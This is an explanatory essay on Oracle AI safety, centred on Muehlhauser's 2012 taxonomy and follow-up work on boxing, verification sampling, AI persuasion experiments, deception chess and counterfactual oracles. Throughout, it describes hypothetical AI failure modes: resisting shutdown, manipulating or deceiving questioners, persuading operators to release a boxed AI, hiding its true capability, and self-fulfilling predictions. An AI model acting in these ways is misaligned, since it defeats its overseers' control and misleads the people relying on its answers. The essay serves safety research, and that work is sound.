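# "A taxonomy of Oracle AIs" (2012) and the safety of question-answering AI

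## What the 2012 post says

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. Oracles come up regularly in discussions of how to make very capable AI safe. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* (2024), an encyclopedia entry on the web forum that hosted much of that discussion, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

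The appeal of an Oracle AI comes from its contrast with agents. In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses outputs whose effects will advance its goal, and the classic worry is that a very capable agent with a slightly wrong goal would do great harm in pursuing it. A machine that has no goals and only provides information seems harmless by comparison. It could still tell people how to cure a disease, while leaving every decision to humans.

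In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, under the username lukeprog, published *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* on LessWrong and argued that this hope mostly fails. The Computer History Museum's profile *Luke Muehlhauser* lists him as Executive Director of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He drew on an old draft by Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, and on conversations with Dewey and the philosopher Nick Beckstead, but he does not say which arguments come from the draft.

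### Friendly AI and "FAI-complete"

Muehlhauser judges every kind of oracle against the difficulty of building a Friendly AI, the term used in the 2000s and 2010s for a powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* (2013) gives two reasons for expecting that task to be hard. The first, "superpower", is that a superintelligence (a system much smarter than the best humans in practically every field) would reach its goals by methods that its designers never considered. The second, "literalness", is that the machine would act on the specification it has, whatever its designers meant by it. Given the goal of maximising human happiness, it might find it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world they would recognise as good.

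A problem is FAI-complete if it is at least as hard as building a Friendly AI, so that solving it would give you one. The term is modeled on "AI-complete", an older piece of programmers' slang. According to the Jargon File's *AI-complete*, programmers used that term for problems whose solution presupposed a human-level machine intelligence, and they based it on "NP-complete", a term for a class of hard computational problems. If a safe oracle is FAI-complete, building one is no easier than building a Friendly AI. LessWrong's *Fai-Complete* (2013) attributes to MIRI the general position that every safe design for a superintelligence is FAI-complete, and Muehlhauser's post applies much the same idea to oracles.

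In *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a LessWrong post of May 2012, a critic collected several definitions of "Friendly AI" then in use. One covered any AI whose actions are beneficial on the whole, and another covered any AI designed to be low-risk. A third, from a paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, required "a stable, desirable utility function". A utility function ranks outcomes numerically, and the system tries to bring about the highest-ranked outcome it can. If "Friendly" only means low-risk, a safe oracle is already a Friendly AI, and calling it FAI-complete is uninformative. The claim is informative only under a more demanding definition, in which a Friendly AI's goals must capture what humans value.

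### True Oracle AIs

Muehlhauser divides oracles into two broad groups, those with goals and those without. A True Oracle AI has the goal of answering questions. People who propose one informally tend to add that it should have no other effect on the outside world and should interpret questions as the questioner would want.

Muehlhauser begins his case against it by observing that answers are actions. The machine takes in questions and data, and its answers affect whoever reads them, so it is not cut off from the rest of the world. Its channel is narrower than a robot's, but he sees no difference in kind. He then assumes that a superintelligence could cause large changes even through a narrow channel, which he calls realistic but does not argue for at length. MIRI offers some support in its FAQ, where it predicts that a superintelligence would find far more persuasive ways of talking people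 into releasing it than anyone can now imagine.

The rest of Muehlhauser's argument is brief, perhaps too brief. The machine picks its answers because they serve its goal, and the answers may change the world a great deal, so he concludes that the machine is safe only if its goal is fully compatible with human values. The goal must therefore contain a full specification of those values. Anyone able to write such a specification and build a machine that follows it could build a Friendly AI instead, so the True Oracle problem is FAI-complete.

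To show what "full" involves, he lists some of the patches that a designer would have to attach to a plain goal of answering questions:

- Do not seize resources by force in order to compute answers.
- Do not resist being switched off.
- Do not coerce or threaten people.
- Do not manipulate people into wanting to help with the computing.
- Do not trick the questioner into asking easy questions.
- Do not hypnotise the questioner into reporting satisfaction.
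- Do not drastically simplify the world to make it easier to predict.
- Do not ask yourself questions.
- Do not create a substitute questioner who asks easy ones.

He calls the list incomplete and says the full version would be virtually endless. Each entry corresponds to a way an AI could get better at answering questions, by some literal measure, while doing something people would hate. For example, it could make the world easier to predict by reducing how much happens in it. MIRI compares this approach to writing a cake recipe as a list of prohibitions (no avocados, no toaster, no vegetables), which a cook could follow completely without making a cake.

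Readers attacked the word "fully" almost at once. One commenter gave a deliberately silly counterexample, an AI motivated to stay in its box and be friendly, but to run wild if it ever gets out. That motivation is safe in a confined oracle and disastrous in a free AI, so a safe oracle does not logically need goals that would be safe in a free AI. Some mix of physical limits and partial motivation might be enough. Another commenter called the passage a bad argument for the right policy. This commenter thought that a channel of a few bits, with no information in the timing of the output, might well contain a superintelligence. The better reasons for caution, in this commenter's view, are that nobody knows how narrow the channel must be, that the AI might pretend to be less capable than it is, and that its operators would be tempted to widen the channel to get more use out of it.

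These objections are sound. The premises that answers are actions and can have large effects imply that the goal has to be safe for everything the machine can bring about by answering, but not that it has to contain all of human value. The list of patches makes the stronger conclusion plausible, because it is hard to see where such a list would stop, but does not prove it.

There is also a difference between being able to build a Friendly AI and having built one. In the discussion under *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a commenter drew this distinction for a "Nanny AI", a proposed AI of limited superintelligence that would only prevent the creation of more advanced ones. One claim is that if you can build a Nanny AI, you can build a Friendly AI. The other is that if you have built a Nanny AI, you have built a Friendly AI. The second claim implies the first, but not the reverse. Muehlhauser's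 conclusion about True Oracles is of the first, weaker kind, so a team that could build either might still prefer to build the oracle. A reader of the oracle post gave a possible reason, which is that the work on human values might come out almost right. This reader's father had goals for his child that did not quite match the child's own. If the father's intelligence were radically enhanced, the reader would rather hear his advice and be wary of it than give him complete power. Similarly, an oracle with nearly correct goals might be survivable where an agent with the same goals is not. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, presents the opposing case more fully and argues that oracles are the safer option.

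### Oracular non-AIs

The second group, Oracular non-AIs, contains the systems most people have in mind when they call an oracle harmless. These are question-answering systems that seek no goal and have no goal-seeking parts, like a "very smart calculator". Muehlhauser doesn't call them AIs because he reserves that term for goal-seekers, a usage that at least one reader disliked, since all his examples are plainly intelligent. Muehlhauser concedes that the group is varied and that nobody has formally specified most of its members, so he argues informally and claims only that many of them are either FAI-complete or unsafe. He sorts them into Advisors, Question-Answerers and Predictors.

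An Advisor takes in data about the real world and computes what we ought to do. Muehlhauser gives two reasons why it is FAI-complete. First, its builders must define "ought" in terms a program can compute, which requires either a complete formal statement of human values or a formal method for finding them. Second, the system must work out which actions would serve those values, which requires a full theory of how to choose means to ends. Builders who had both could make a Friendly AI by letting a machine carry out the advice.

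One commenter proposed to get around this with narrower questions, such as which of three given options would best satisfy a utility function that the user supplies. The user could then improve the function and ask again. This makes the system's task easier because the user provides the values, but the system then ranks options by those values instead of computing what we ought to do.

The second kind, the Question-Answerer, takes in data and a question and computes the answer. Muehlhauser imagines somebody asking it what we ought to do. If it can answer, it is an Advisor and FAI-complete. If it cannot, he argues, many of its answers are "radically unsafe", because it may recommend actions without any grasp of the human values that determine whether they are safe. According to LessWrong's entry on oracle AI, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued in his essay *Dreams of Friendliness*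 that you could ask any oracle "What should I do?" and that one able to answer correctly would be FAI-complete. Muehlhauser adds the argument about the danger of an oracle that cannot answer. He also warns that even if people find safe uses for a Question-Answerer, someone still has to build it without any goal-seeking techniques.

The last kind, the Predictor, gives probabilities for future data. Muehlhauser claims that a sufficiently powerful Predictor would act as if its goal were to make the world match its predictions, because it would take into account the effect of announcing them.

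The methods used to build such systems could create further hazards. Many proposals rely on what Muehlhauser calls metacomputation, which means very large searches over possible programs. His examples are Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that weighs every program that could have produced the data and favours shorter ones, and program evolution, which breeds programs by variation and selection. Such a search runs an enormous number of programs that nobody has inspected. Some might be sentient and suffer, or might amount to simulations of human beings, in which case running them would itself be morally wrong. The search might also find an unfriendly AI and fail to contain it. Muehlhauser lists a third danger, "ambient control by a superintelligence", but doesn't explain the phrase. On LessWrong at the time, it referred to influence without physical contact. If a program's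 output depends on its reasoning about what some powerful agent would do, that agent can shape the output simply by being the sort of agent it is.

These are the most speculative lines in the post, and a commenter asked what evidence there was that any of this was physically or economically feasible. The commenter also quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who took the prospect of superhuman AI seriously but thought the link between Solomonoff induction and real intelligence "rather wildly speculative". These hazards also depend on how the system is built, and a question-answering system built another way would not have them.

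### What disaster does a Question-Answerer add?

In a comment thread under the post, a reader challenged the dilemma about the Question-Answerer by asking what is wrong with one that is not Friendly. The reader accepted that such a machine could not say what is safe, but argued that without goals it would not try to persuade anyone that a dangerous thing was safe, either. People already get answers from tools that cannot assess safety and judge the safety themselves, the reader said, and asked for an example of a disaster such a machine could cause.

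The first answers were partly joking. One was that the machine might misunderstand a request for a cake recipe and return one for gray goo, hypothetical self-copying nanomachines that consume everything around them. Another was that the recipe might produce a real cake that later turns into gray goo. The original reader did not believe the two recipes could look alike. The reader conceded that some harmful recipes surely resemble useful ones, but asked whether a machine without goals was any more likely to produce one than a human working alone.

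A more serious reply was that an answer might satisfy the question but violate an unstated background assumption. The obvious example is a cure for cancer that eradicates all cellular life, but nobody would fall for that. The commenter admitted that it is harder to invent an example people would fall for, and suggested looking among technologies that alter the mind. The reader answered that governments already require safety tests, with stricter ones for drugs than for toys. An unfriendly AI with its own goals could set out to pass the tests and do harm afterwards. The reader argued that a Question-Answerer has no such aim, so a dangerous design from it would pass about as often as one from a well-meaning but not fully competent human. On reflection, the reader wanted an example of a disaster that becomes less plausible if a human replaces the machine.

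In the comments under the post, someone asked whether it would help if the oracle gave a rationale for everything it said. The reply used the example of a synthetic microbe that makes healthy bacon. The oracle could return the genome with a document on how well the microbe makes bacon, but the reader would still wonder what else it does. The oracle could also return every design it considered, with its reasons for rejecting each, but no human could check that much material. This worry applies even if the oracle has no hidden motive, as long as people can't adequately test its answers. A human inventor rarely produces many answers of that kind.

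A separate comment discusses the risk posed by the people asking the questions. Becoming an expert in something harmful now takes years of work, which deters most people. With a capable Question-Answerer, they would only have to type a question, and even someone who built the system for good purposes might give in to temptation once. Markets, governments and moral scruples would also stop guiding research, which would instead proceed in whatever order was easiest for the computer.

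The appeal to safety tests also has a weakness that the thread did not explore. It holds as long as the question put to the system doesn't mention the tests. If a company asks for a compound that will pass the regulator's trials, passing becomes part of what the system searches for, and the possible answers include compounds that pass for the wrong reasons. The trials are then weaker evidence of safety, even though no one intended to deceive the regulator.

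Much of the disagreement is about what "unsafe" means. As another commenter put it, an answer can be unsafe in the way that any new human knowledge is, or in the far worse way particular to an unfriendly AI. Unchecked designs and easy misuse are dangers of the first kind, though on a larger scale than usual. Muehlhauser's dilemma gives good reason to expect these dangers, especially when people ask for plans and designs and much less when they ask for a fact, but not to expect the worse kind from a system that truly has no goals. One person who answered the reader's request for a disaster scenario argued that other teams will build an unfriendly AI if everyone waits for a perfect solution, so a quick, slightly flawed plan, which a Question-Answerer might be, could be better than a slow, flawless one.

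| Type | Definition | Problem according to Muehlhauser |
|---|---|---|
| True Oracle AI | Goal-seeking AI whose goal is to answer questions | Safe only if its goal contains human values in full; FAI-complete |
| Advisor (Oracular non-AI) | Computes what we ought to do | Needs formalised human values and a full theory of choosing means to ends; FAI-complete |
| Question-Answerer (Oracular non-AI) | Computes the answer to a given question | Either an Advisor in effect, or likely to recommend unsafe actions |
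| Predictor (Oracular non-AI) | Gives probabilities for future data | If very powerful, acts as if it had the goal of making its predictions come true |

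## The case that oracles are safer than agents

Muehlhauser had asked what goals an oracle would need to be safe. In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked instead whether people could safely use an AI as an oracle even if it would be unsafe when free to act.

"A taxonomy of Oracle AIs" sorts the questions people might ask an oracle into predictions and problems. A prediction concerns what will happen, possibly if somebody takes a certain action first. A problem calls for a solution, such as a cure for a disease. The paper advises users to prefer questions whose answers people can check, and to act on answers in ways they can reverse. A mathematical proof suits this advice well, because a mathematician can check it line by line and a mistake does little harm. A newly designed microbe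 is much riskier, since tests may miss some of its effects and nobody can recall it after release.

### Three kinds of safeguard

Most of "A taxonomy of Oracle AIs" reviews ways to control an oracle. Some of them limit what the machine can do. The basic example is physical isolation, which means running the AI on sealed hardware whose only link to the world is its answers. The paper recommends this for every oracle project but argues that it is not enough, because people still have to read the answers. It is more critical of confining the AI to a simulated world, and warns against relying on this naively.

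Designers could also try to shape what the AI wants. For example, they could restrict its goal in space and time, so that it cares only about what happens inside its box during the next hour. It would then have no reason to make plans for the rest of the world. "A taxonomy of Oracle AIs" describes this approach as promising but says it requires a better understanding of how AI motivation works. Nobody could yet define "inside the box" or "the next hour" precisely enough to program them, though the paper suggests that a few good ideas might solve this problem.

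The remaining methods check the answers. For instance, operators could verify a random sample, which the authors regard as a useful addition to other safeguards but not a guarantee. Errors could remain even if the sample contained none. Suppose the operators verify 1,000 random answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The operators can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%, but a rate of 0.3% would still produce about 30 false answers in the next 10,000.

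An error rate of 30 in 10,000 may be tolerable if the errors are ordinary mistakes, but a deceptive oracle might need only one false answer. If just one of 10,000 answers is false, operators who check 1,000 of them have a 10% chance of finding it, and they would have to check 9,500 for a 95% chance. The limit is also much looser for any particular kind of question. If only 20 of the 1,000 verified answers were about drug design, the same calculation allows an error rate of up to 14% on that subject. People will also want an oracle most for questions they cannot answer themselves, and those are often the hardest to verify.

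Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom call their review "generally discouraging". They consider isolation necessary but insufficient, and they think the other methods range from inadequate to dangerous. But they also conclude that the oracle problem is "strictly simpler" than the general problem of AI safety, and that confinement gives designers more tools. They therefore recommend steering research on very capable AI towards oracles.

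### Why the problem might be "strictly simpler"

Any goal that is safe in an AI that is free to act should also be safe in one that is confined and can only answer questions, because confinement only removes options. Some other goals are safe only under confinement, as in the silly example of an AI that is friendly only in its box. An oracle therefore has a wider range of safe goals than a free AI.

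It therefore doesn't follow that building a safe oracle is FAI-complete. Someone might find one of the extra goals and use it to build a safe oracle, but that goal would not provide a Friendly AI.

But the argument doesn't show whether the extra goals are useful. They make a safe goal strictly easier to find, though the difference could be negligible. The silly example has this weakness because its goal includes being friendly while confined, so its designers would have to know how to specify friendliness, which is the hard part. To show that the difference matters, someone would need to find a goal that is safe only under confinement and much easier to specify than human values.

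The goal restricted to one box and one hour is a better candidate. An unconfined AI with this goal might still do a lot of damage within the hour, but a confined one would have few ways to do any. Defining the goal also wouldn't require defining human values. Designers in 2012 could not define it precisely, but doing so would make the oracle problem easier in practice as well as in theory.

The first premise also has a small problem. Confinement limits what an AI can learn as well as what it can do, so a well-meaning AI that cannot observe the results of its advice might give harmful advice that it would have corrected if it were free. This is a reason to be careful about what "safe" means, but it hardly makes confinement the more dangerous choice overall.

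### Armstrong's parable and the problem of misuse

Armstrong also made the case for oracles in a parable on LessWrong. A moderator asks Hitler and Gandhi what each would want a superintelligence to do, and both give endless lists that have nothing in common. The moderator then asks what they would want from a superintelligent oracle, and they answer together that it should stay in its box and answer questions accurately. On this view, the designers of an oracle do not have to settle whose values it should serve. A commenter added that rival groups would each try to steer a Friendly AI toward their own goals, but with an oracle each would just want a copy, so even enemies could work together on making it safe.

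One reader objected that both men would also have agreed on "obey my commands". Agreement on a short instruction does not make it easy to specify or safe to carry out. Someone replied that "obey my commands" describes a genie, an AI that carries out orders, but not a safe genie, which would have to follow the intentions behind its orders and extend them to unusual cases. They thought that a safe genie would have to be Friendly and a safe oracle would not, but admitted this was a judgement call.

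Telling an oracle to answer accurately can leave as much unspecified as telling an AI to obey. Commenters gave the example of asking an oracle how to minimise the number of future human deaths. Any method that stops people from having children would be a correct answer, since people who are never born cannot die.

A more serious objection is that an oracle can be dangerous even when it answers a question exactly as the questioner intended. If a villain asks how to make a virus that would kill everyone, an accurate answer is dangerous. Hitler and Gandhi agree about their own oracles, but each would want the other's oracle to refuse some questions, and they would disagree about which ones.

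The thread contains several replies to this objection. One commenter suggested screening the questions before they reach the oracle, but the screeners would then have to recognise a harmful purpose behind a harmless-looking question. Another reply was that people would make a habit of asking the oracle about the consequences of its answers. A critic pointed out that nobody can list all the consequences of anything, and that an oracle able to pick out the ones people care about would already need to understand human values. One commenter hoped that widespread access to oracles would deter attacks, as nuclear weapons have, and another warned against generalising from so few cases.

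None of these replies removes the problem of misuse. The "strictly simpler" argument is about what the machine will do because of its own goals, not what its users will do with it. An oracle may be worse than a Friendly AI here, because a Friendly AI would refuse to help the villain. A defender of oracles in the same discussion thought there was little chance of solving Friendly AI in time, and preferred to build a safe oracle first and use it to help design a Friendly AI. That plan requires somebody to control who may ask the oracle questions in the meantime.

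### Can answers alone move people?

An isolated oracle can affect the world only through its answers. How dangerous that is depends partly on whether text alone can get people to act against their own interests.

For years the best-known evidence came from informal games that Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002. He played an AI in a box and tried, by text, to persuade a gatekeeper to let him out. The gatekeepers were volunteers who were sure that no argument could succeed. Yudkowsky won the first two games, then won one and lost two of three later games for higher stakes. He never published the transcripts, and five games without a comparison group are very weak evidence. Researchers have since run large controlled experiments, so the games are now of historical interest.

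The early results did not show an advantage for AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Some participants watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, and others talked with a chatbot. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisement, and on one measure it was slightly less so. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four other models in August 2025. Those chatbots moved opinion by 0.203 scale points on average, compared with 0.135 for human persuasion.

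*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) investigated what makes a chatbot persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and measured their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Training a model for persuasion raised its effect by up to 51%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its factual claims inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of one model's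 effect remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, reports the toughest comparison with humans and covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for bonuses. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, it was still 4.1 points ahead.

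The researchers also slowed the AI down to a human writing speed and cut its messages by about four fifths, from about 294 words to 55. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This is some of the best evidence that narrowing an oracle's channel reduces its influence, but the AI lost only about 30% of its persuasive effect and was still as persuasive as a coached champion. The experiment did not test an oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers, which would have a far narrower channel.

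People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. At least in a single conversation, people often can't judge answers for themselves, which weakens the argument by a reader of Muehlhauser's post that they can judge an oracle's answers as they do with other tools.

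Persuasive AI can change what people do as well as what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments in which they asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. In the expert comparison, the AI and professional fundraisers also tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

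These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the donation experiment.

None of this involves people doing themselves serious harm. Participants lose little by signing a petition or giving away part of a pound, and they may have been glad they did it. The most direct evidence on harmful choices is a randomised trial with 233 people, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). Participants rated their options before and after talking with an AI agent. Those whose agent had a hidden aim shifted towards harmful options and away from beneficial ones. Giving the agent a set of established manipulation techniques did not increase this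 shift. The trial was small and measured ratings rather than actions with real consequences, but it suggests that an agent with a hidden aim can steer people towards harmful options without being given those techniques.

In most of these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong et al., 2026) tested an AI without that instruction. The study had 572 participants, some of whom acted as advisers. The rest decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. On average, they donated £25.80 after talking with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 with no advice. The differences were not statistically significant, though the samples were too small to exclude an effect of a few pounds. Participants still rated the AI as more trustworthy and more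 convincing than the human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials, but in conversation it suggested donating about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers.

So text from an AI instructed to persuade can change opinions and easy actions, often more than text from an expert human, while advice from an AI without that instruction had no detectable effect on this decision. This supports the claim in "A taxonomy of Oracle AIs" that isolation is not enough for an oracle with its own goals. It also gives some support to the hope that a question-answerer without goals would be much less dangerous.

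### Chess with advisers who may be lying

Persuasion experiments measure how much people change their minds, but not whether they can get good advice from a source they distrust, as an oracle's users would need to do. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, including Armstrong, 2020) proposes a way to study this. A chess player receives advice from a much stronger program, which is randomly assigned at the start of the game to help the player win or to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not which assignment was made, and the odds are bad enough that ignoring all the advice would be better than following all of it. The aim is to find out whether the player can do better still by following some of it.

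They proposed to train the player, the opponent and both kinds of oracle by machine learning, as DeepMind had trained its chess program AlphaZero through self-play. Humans could take the player's place later. The player would choose a move before hearing the oracle's advice, then either keep that move or switch to one the oracle had suggested, so that the experiment would show whether the advice made a difference. A key result would be how likely an oracle must be to be friendly before the player stops ignoring it. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for the use of powerful oracles than one of 20%.

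Some situations would teach researchers little. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and only the oracle knows which. The player should follow the advice whenever the chance that the oracle is friendly exceeds one in ten, the odds of a random guess being right. A chess player in a nearly lost position is in much the same situation. Cases are more interesting when the player has something to lose and can partly judge the advice. Even a friendly oracle would have trouble there, since the best moves can look strange to a weaker player and a hostile oracle can give the same assurances.

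No one appears to have published a study with trained chess oracles of this kind. The closest work is a pair of informal games with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first. In each game, three stronger players advised a weak player against a computer opponent, but two of the advisers secretly wanted the weak player to lose.

The player in the first game won. He judged the moves instead of trying to work out who was honest, and avoided risky positions even when several advisers recommended them. Afterwards he put a 70% probability on one of the deceivers being the honest adviser. That deceiver had planned to earn his trust and betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the chance never came. The deceiver had also invented a worry about a trapped queen to discourage a move that all the advisers thought was strong. The worry turned out to be correct and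 saved the player from a serious blunder.

In the second game the gap in skill was wider, and the player, a beginner, lost. With time running out, he captured a rook on a deceiver's advice, although the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible mistake. The honest adviser could not explain long sequences of moves to someone so new to chess, so they mostly discussed general principles, on which the deceivers could sound just as convincing. But the player was also confused about chess notation and did not know there were two liars.

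The organiser ran only these two games, too few to support a conclusion. The difference between them is consistent with a concern about the whole oracle approach, that people can use advice they distrust only while they understand enough to judge it. A superintelligent oracle would be much further ahead of its users than these advisers were of the beginner.

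## Predictions that change what they predict

An oracle can influence events without misleading anyone. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money, and the bank may fail because of the announcement. Such a prediction is called self-affecting, or "performative" in the technical literature. Muehlhauser bases the most original claim in his post on these predictions. He argues that a powerful enough Predictor, an oracle that only gives probabilities for future data, behaves as if it had a goal.

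### From accurate forecasts to a goal

Muehlhauser calls this surprising because, in theory, a Predictor only applies Bayes' law, the rule for updating probabilities based on evidence. It doesn't search its possible outputs for a good one.

Muehlhauser argues that a powerful Predictor, given enough data about the real world, will put most of its probability on an accurate model of that world. That model includes the Predictor itself, being asked the current question. To find the probability of an event, the Predictor has to work out what happens in the model, including how people react to its answer, so the probability it is calculating depends on the probability it is about to give. He concludes that the Predictor "selects" predictions that make themselves accurate, and so has an implicit goal that the world should match its predictions, which people may not share.

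Let *q*(*p*) be the true chance of an event once people have heard the forecast *p*. A forecast is a fixed point if *q*(*p*) = *p*, so it is still correct after people hear it. If nobody reacts to forecasts, *q* is the same whatever the Predictor announces, and the only fixed point is the ordinary correct forecast.

Several readers of the post rejected the last step of the argument. One saw no reason why a method like Solomonoff induction would prefer correct predictions to incorrect ones. Another thought that a predictor might be unable to use its influence to make itself more accurate. A third argued that the loop only shows that the design is incomplete, because someone still has to decide what the program does when the right answer depends on the answer it gives. The program could choose the most accurate option, or it could output "LOOPY" whenever its would-be predictions vary too much.

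A commenter also raised two awkward cases. Every answer is a fixed point if *q*(*p*) = *p*, and none is if the event is certain when the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise. A simplified epidemic is an example of the second case. A forecast of many infections leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few infections leads it to do nothing, so many people are infected.

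These readers were right about the argument as Muehlhauser stated it. He shows that an accurate Predictor must solve an equation that includes its own answer, but he doesn't show how it chooses among solutions when there are several. His conclusion does follow for a predictor that chooses the answer with the highest expected score.

### What a score-maximising predictor would announce

A proper scoring rule is a way of rewarding forecasts under which reporting your true expectation earns the most, provided that the report doesn't affect the outcome. A common one penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

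(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true chance, *q*. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when *q* is one half. An ordinary forecaster can't change the second term, so it minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its honest estimate. A forecaster whose answers change *q* can also lower the penalty by making the event more predictable.

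Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank fails with probability 0.05 if the published risk is below one half, and with probability 0.99 otherwise. Both 0.05 and 0.99 are fixed points. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for announcing 0.05, and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for announcing 0.99. A score-maximising predictor therefore announces 0.99 and causes the failure. Its track record would look excellent, because 99% of such banks would fail, matching its forecasts.

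When every forecast is a fixed point, the same predictor does best by announcing 0 or 1, which makes the event impossible or certain. When there is no fixed point, it does best by announcing 0.5, and the event then never happens.

A predictor can get a lower penalty by giving a wrong answer when a correct one is available. Suppose that a forecast *p* of a strike makes the chance of a strike 0.2 + 0.5*p*, because workers are more willing to join a strike that looks likely. The only accurate forecast, or fixed point, is 0.4, which has an expected squared-error penalty of 0.24. If the predictor announces 0, the chance falls to 0.2 and the expected penalty to 0.2, so it reports that a strike is impossible when the chance is one in five.

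*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point (a forecast that matches the probabilities that result from making it), unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1. In 948 random simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. The paper also showed that, for yes-or-no questions, a suitable scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence is limited. But such a rule must penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and it still rewards the predictor for choosing one fixed point over another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

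All this assumes that the predictor takes its own influence into account when choosing an answer. Ordinary training on historical data doesn't directly reward that, because forecasts can't change past events. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways a model could still come to do it. A model might search over possible predictions and compare their expected scores. Developers or markets might keep whichever models score best after deployment. A model trained only on the past might generalise badly once its answers have effects. Developers might also move to training methods that don't adjust a model in small steps. Hudson doesn't show that any of these has happened with a current system.

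Oesterheld and colleagues also studied training that avoids the problem. At each step, the system adjusts its forecast to fit the outcomes that its previous forecast produced, treating those outcomes as given. Under suitable conditions this leads to a fixed point, but the system doesn't choose which one. In the bank example, a system that starts with a forecast below one half would move to 0.05, and one that starts above it would move to 0.99. The system isn't pursuing a goal, but the bank may still fail because of where the forecast happened to start.

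### Forecasts that nobody reads

In 2012 a commenter under Muehlhauser's post suggested a way to keep the Predictor's forecasts from depending on their own effects. The Predictor would contain a quantum random number generator and, with some small probability, would output "no predictions today, run me again tomorrow". All its forecasts would describe what happens if it gives that output. Another reader doubted that this would work, because the Predictor might be unable to identify the simulation of itself in its world model, and so unable to apply the assumption that it gives that output.

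In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed this kind of idea into a design they call a counterfactual oracle, which changes the reward so that nobody has to tell the machine what to assume about itself. They made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible outputs would get people to release it.

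After each question, a random event occasionally hides the oracle's answer for good. The paper calls this an erasure. An automated system then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

R = I_E S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't.

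The oracle maximizes its expected reward by answering E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure. Episodes without an erasure contribute nothing, so the expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected score given an erasure. The random device sets that probability, so the answer can't change it. Nobody reads the answer after an erasure, so it can't change F in those episodes either. With squared error, the expected penalty given an erasure is the variance of F plus the squared distance between the answer o and F's expected value, both calculated given an erasure. The oracle controls only the distance, which is zero when o equals E(F | E).

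The oracle therefore has no incentive to influence its readers. A message that persuaded them to release it would not increase its reward, which is already fixed at zero when they read the message. In the bank example, if the risk without any forecast is 0.05, the oracle answers 0.05, and the depositors stay calm.

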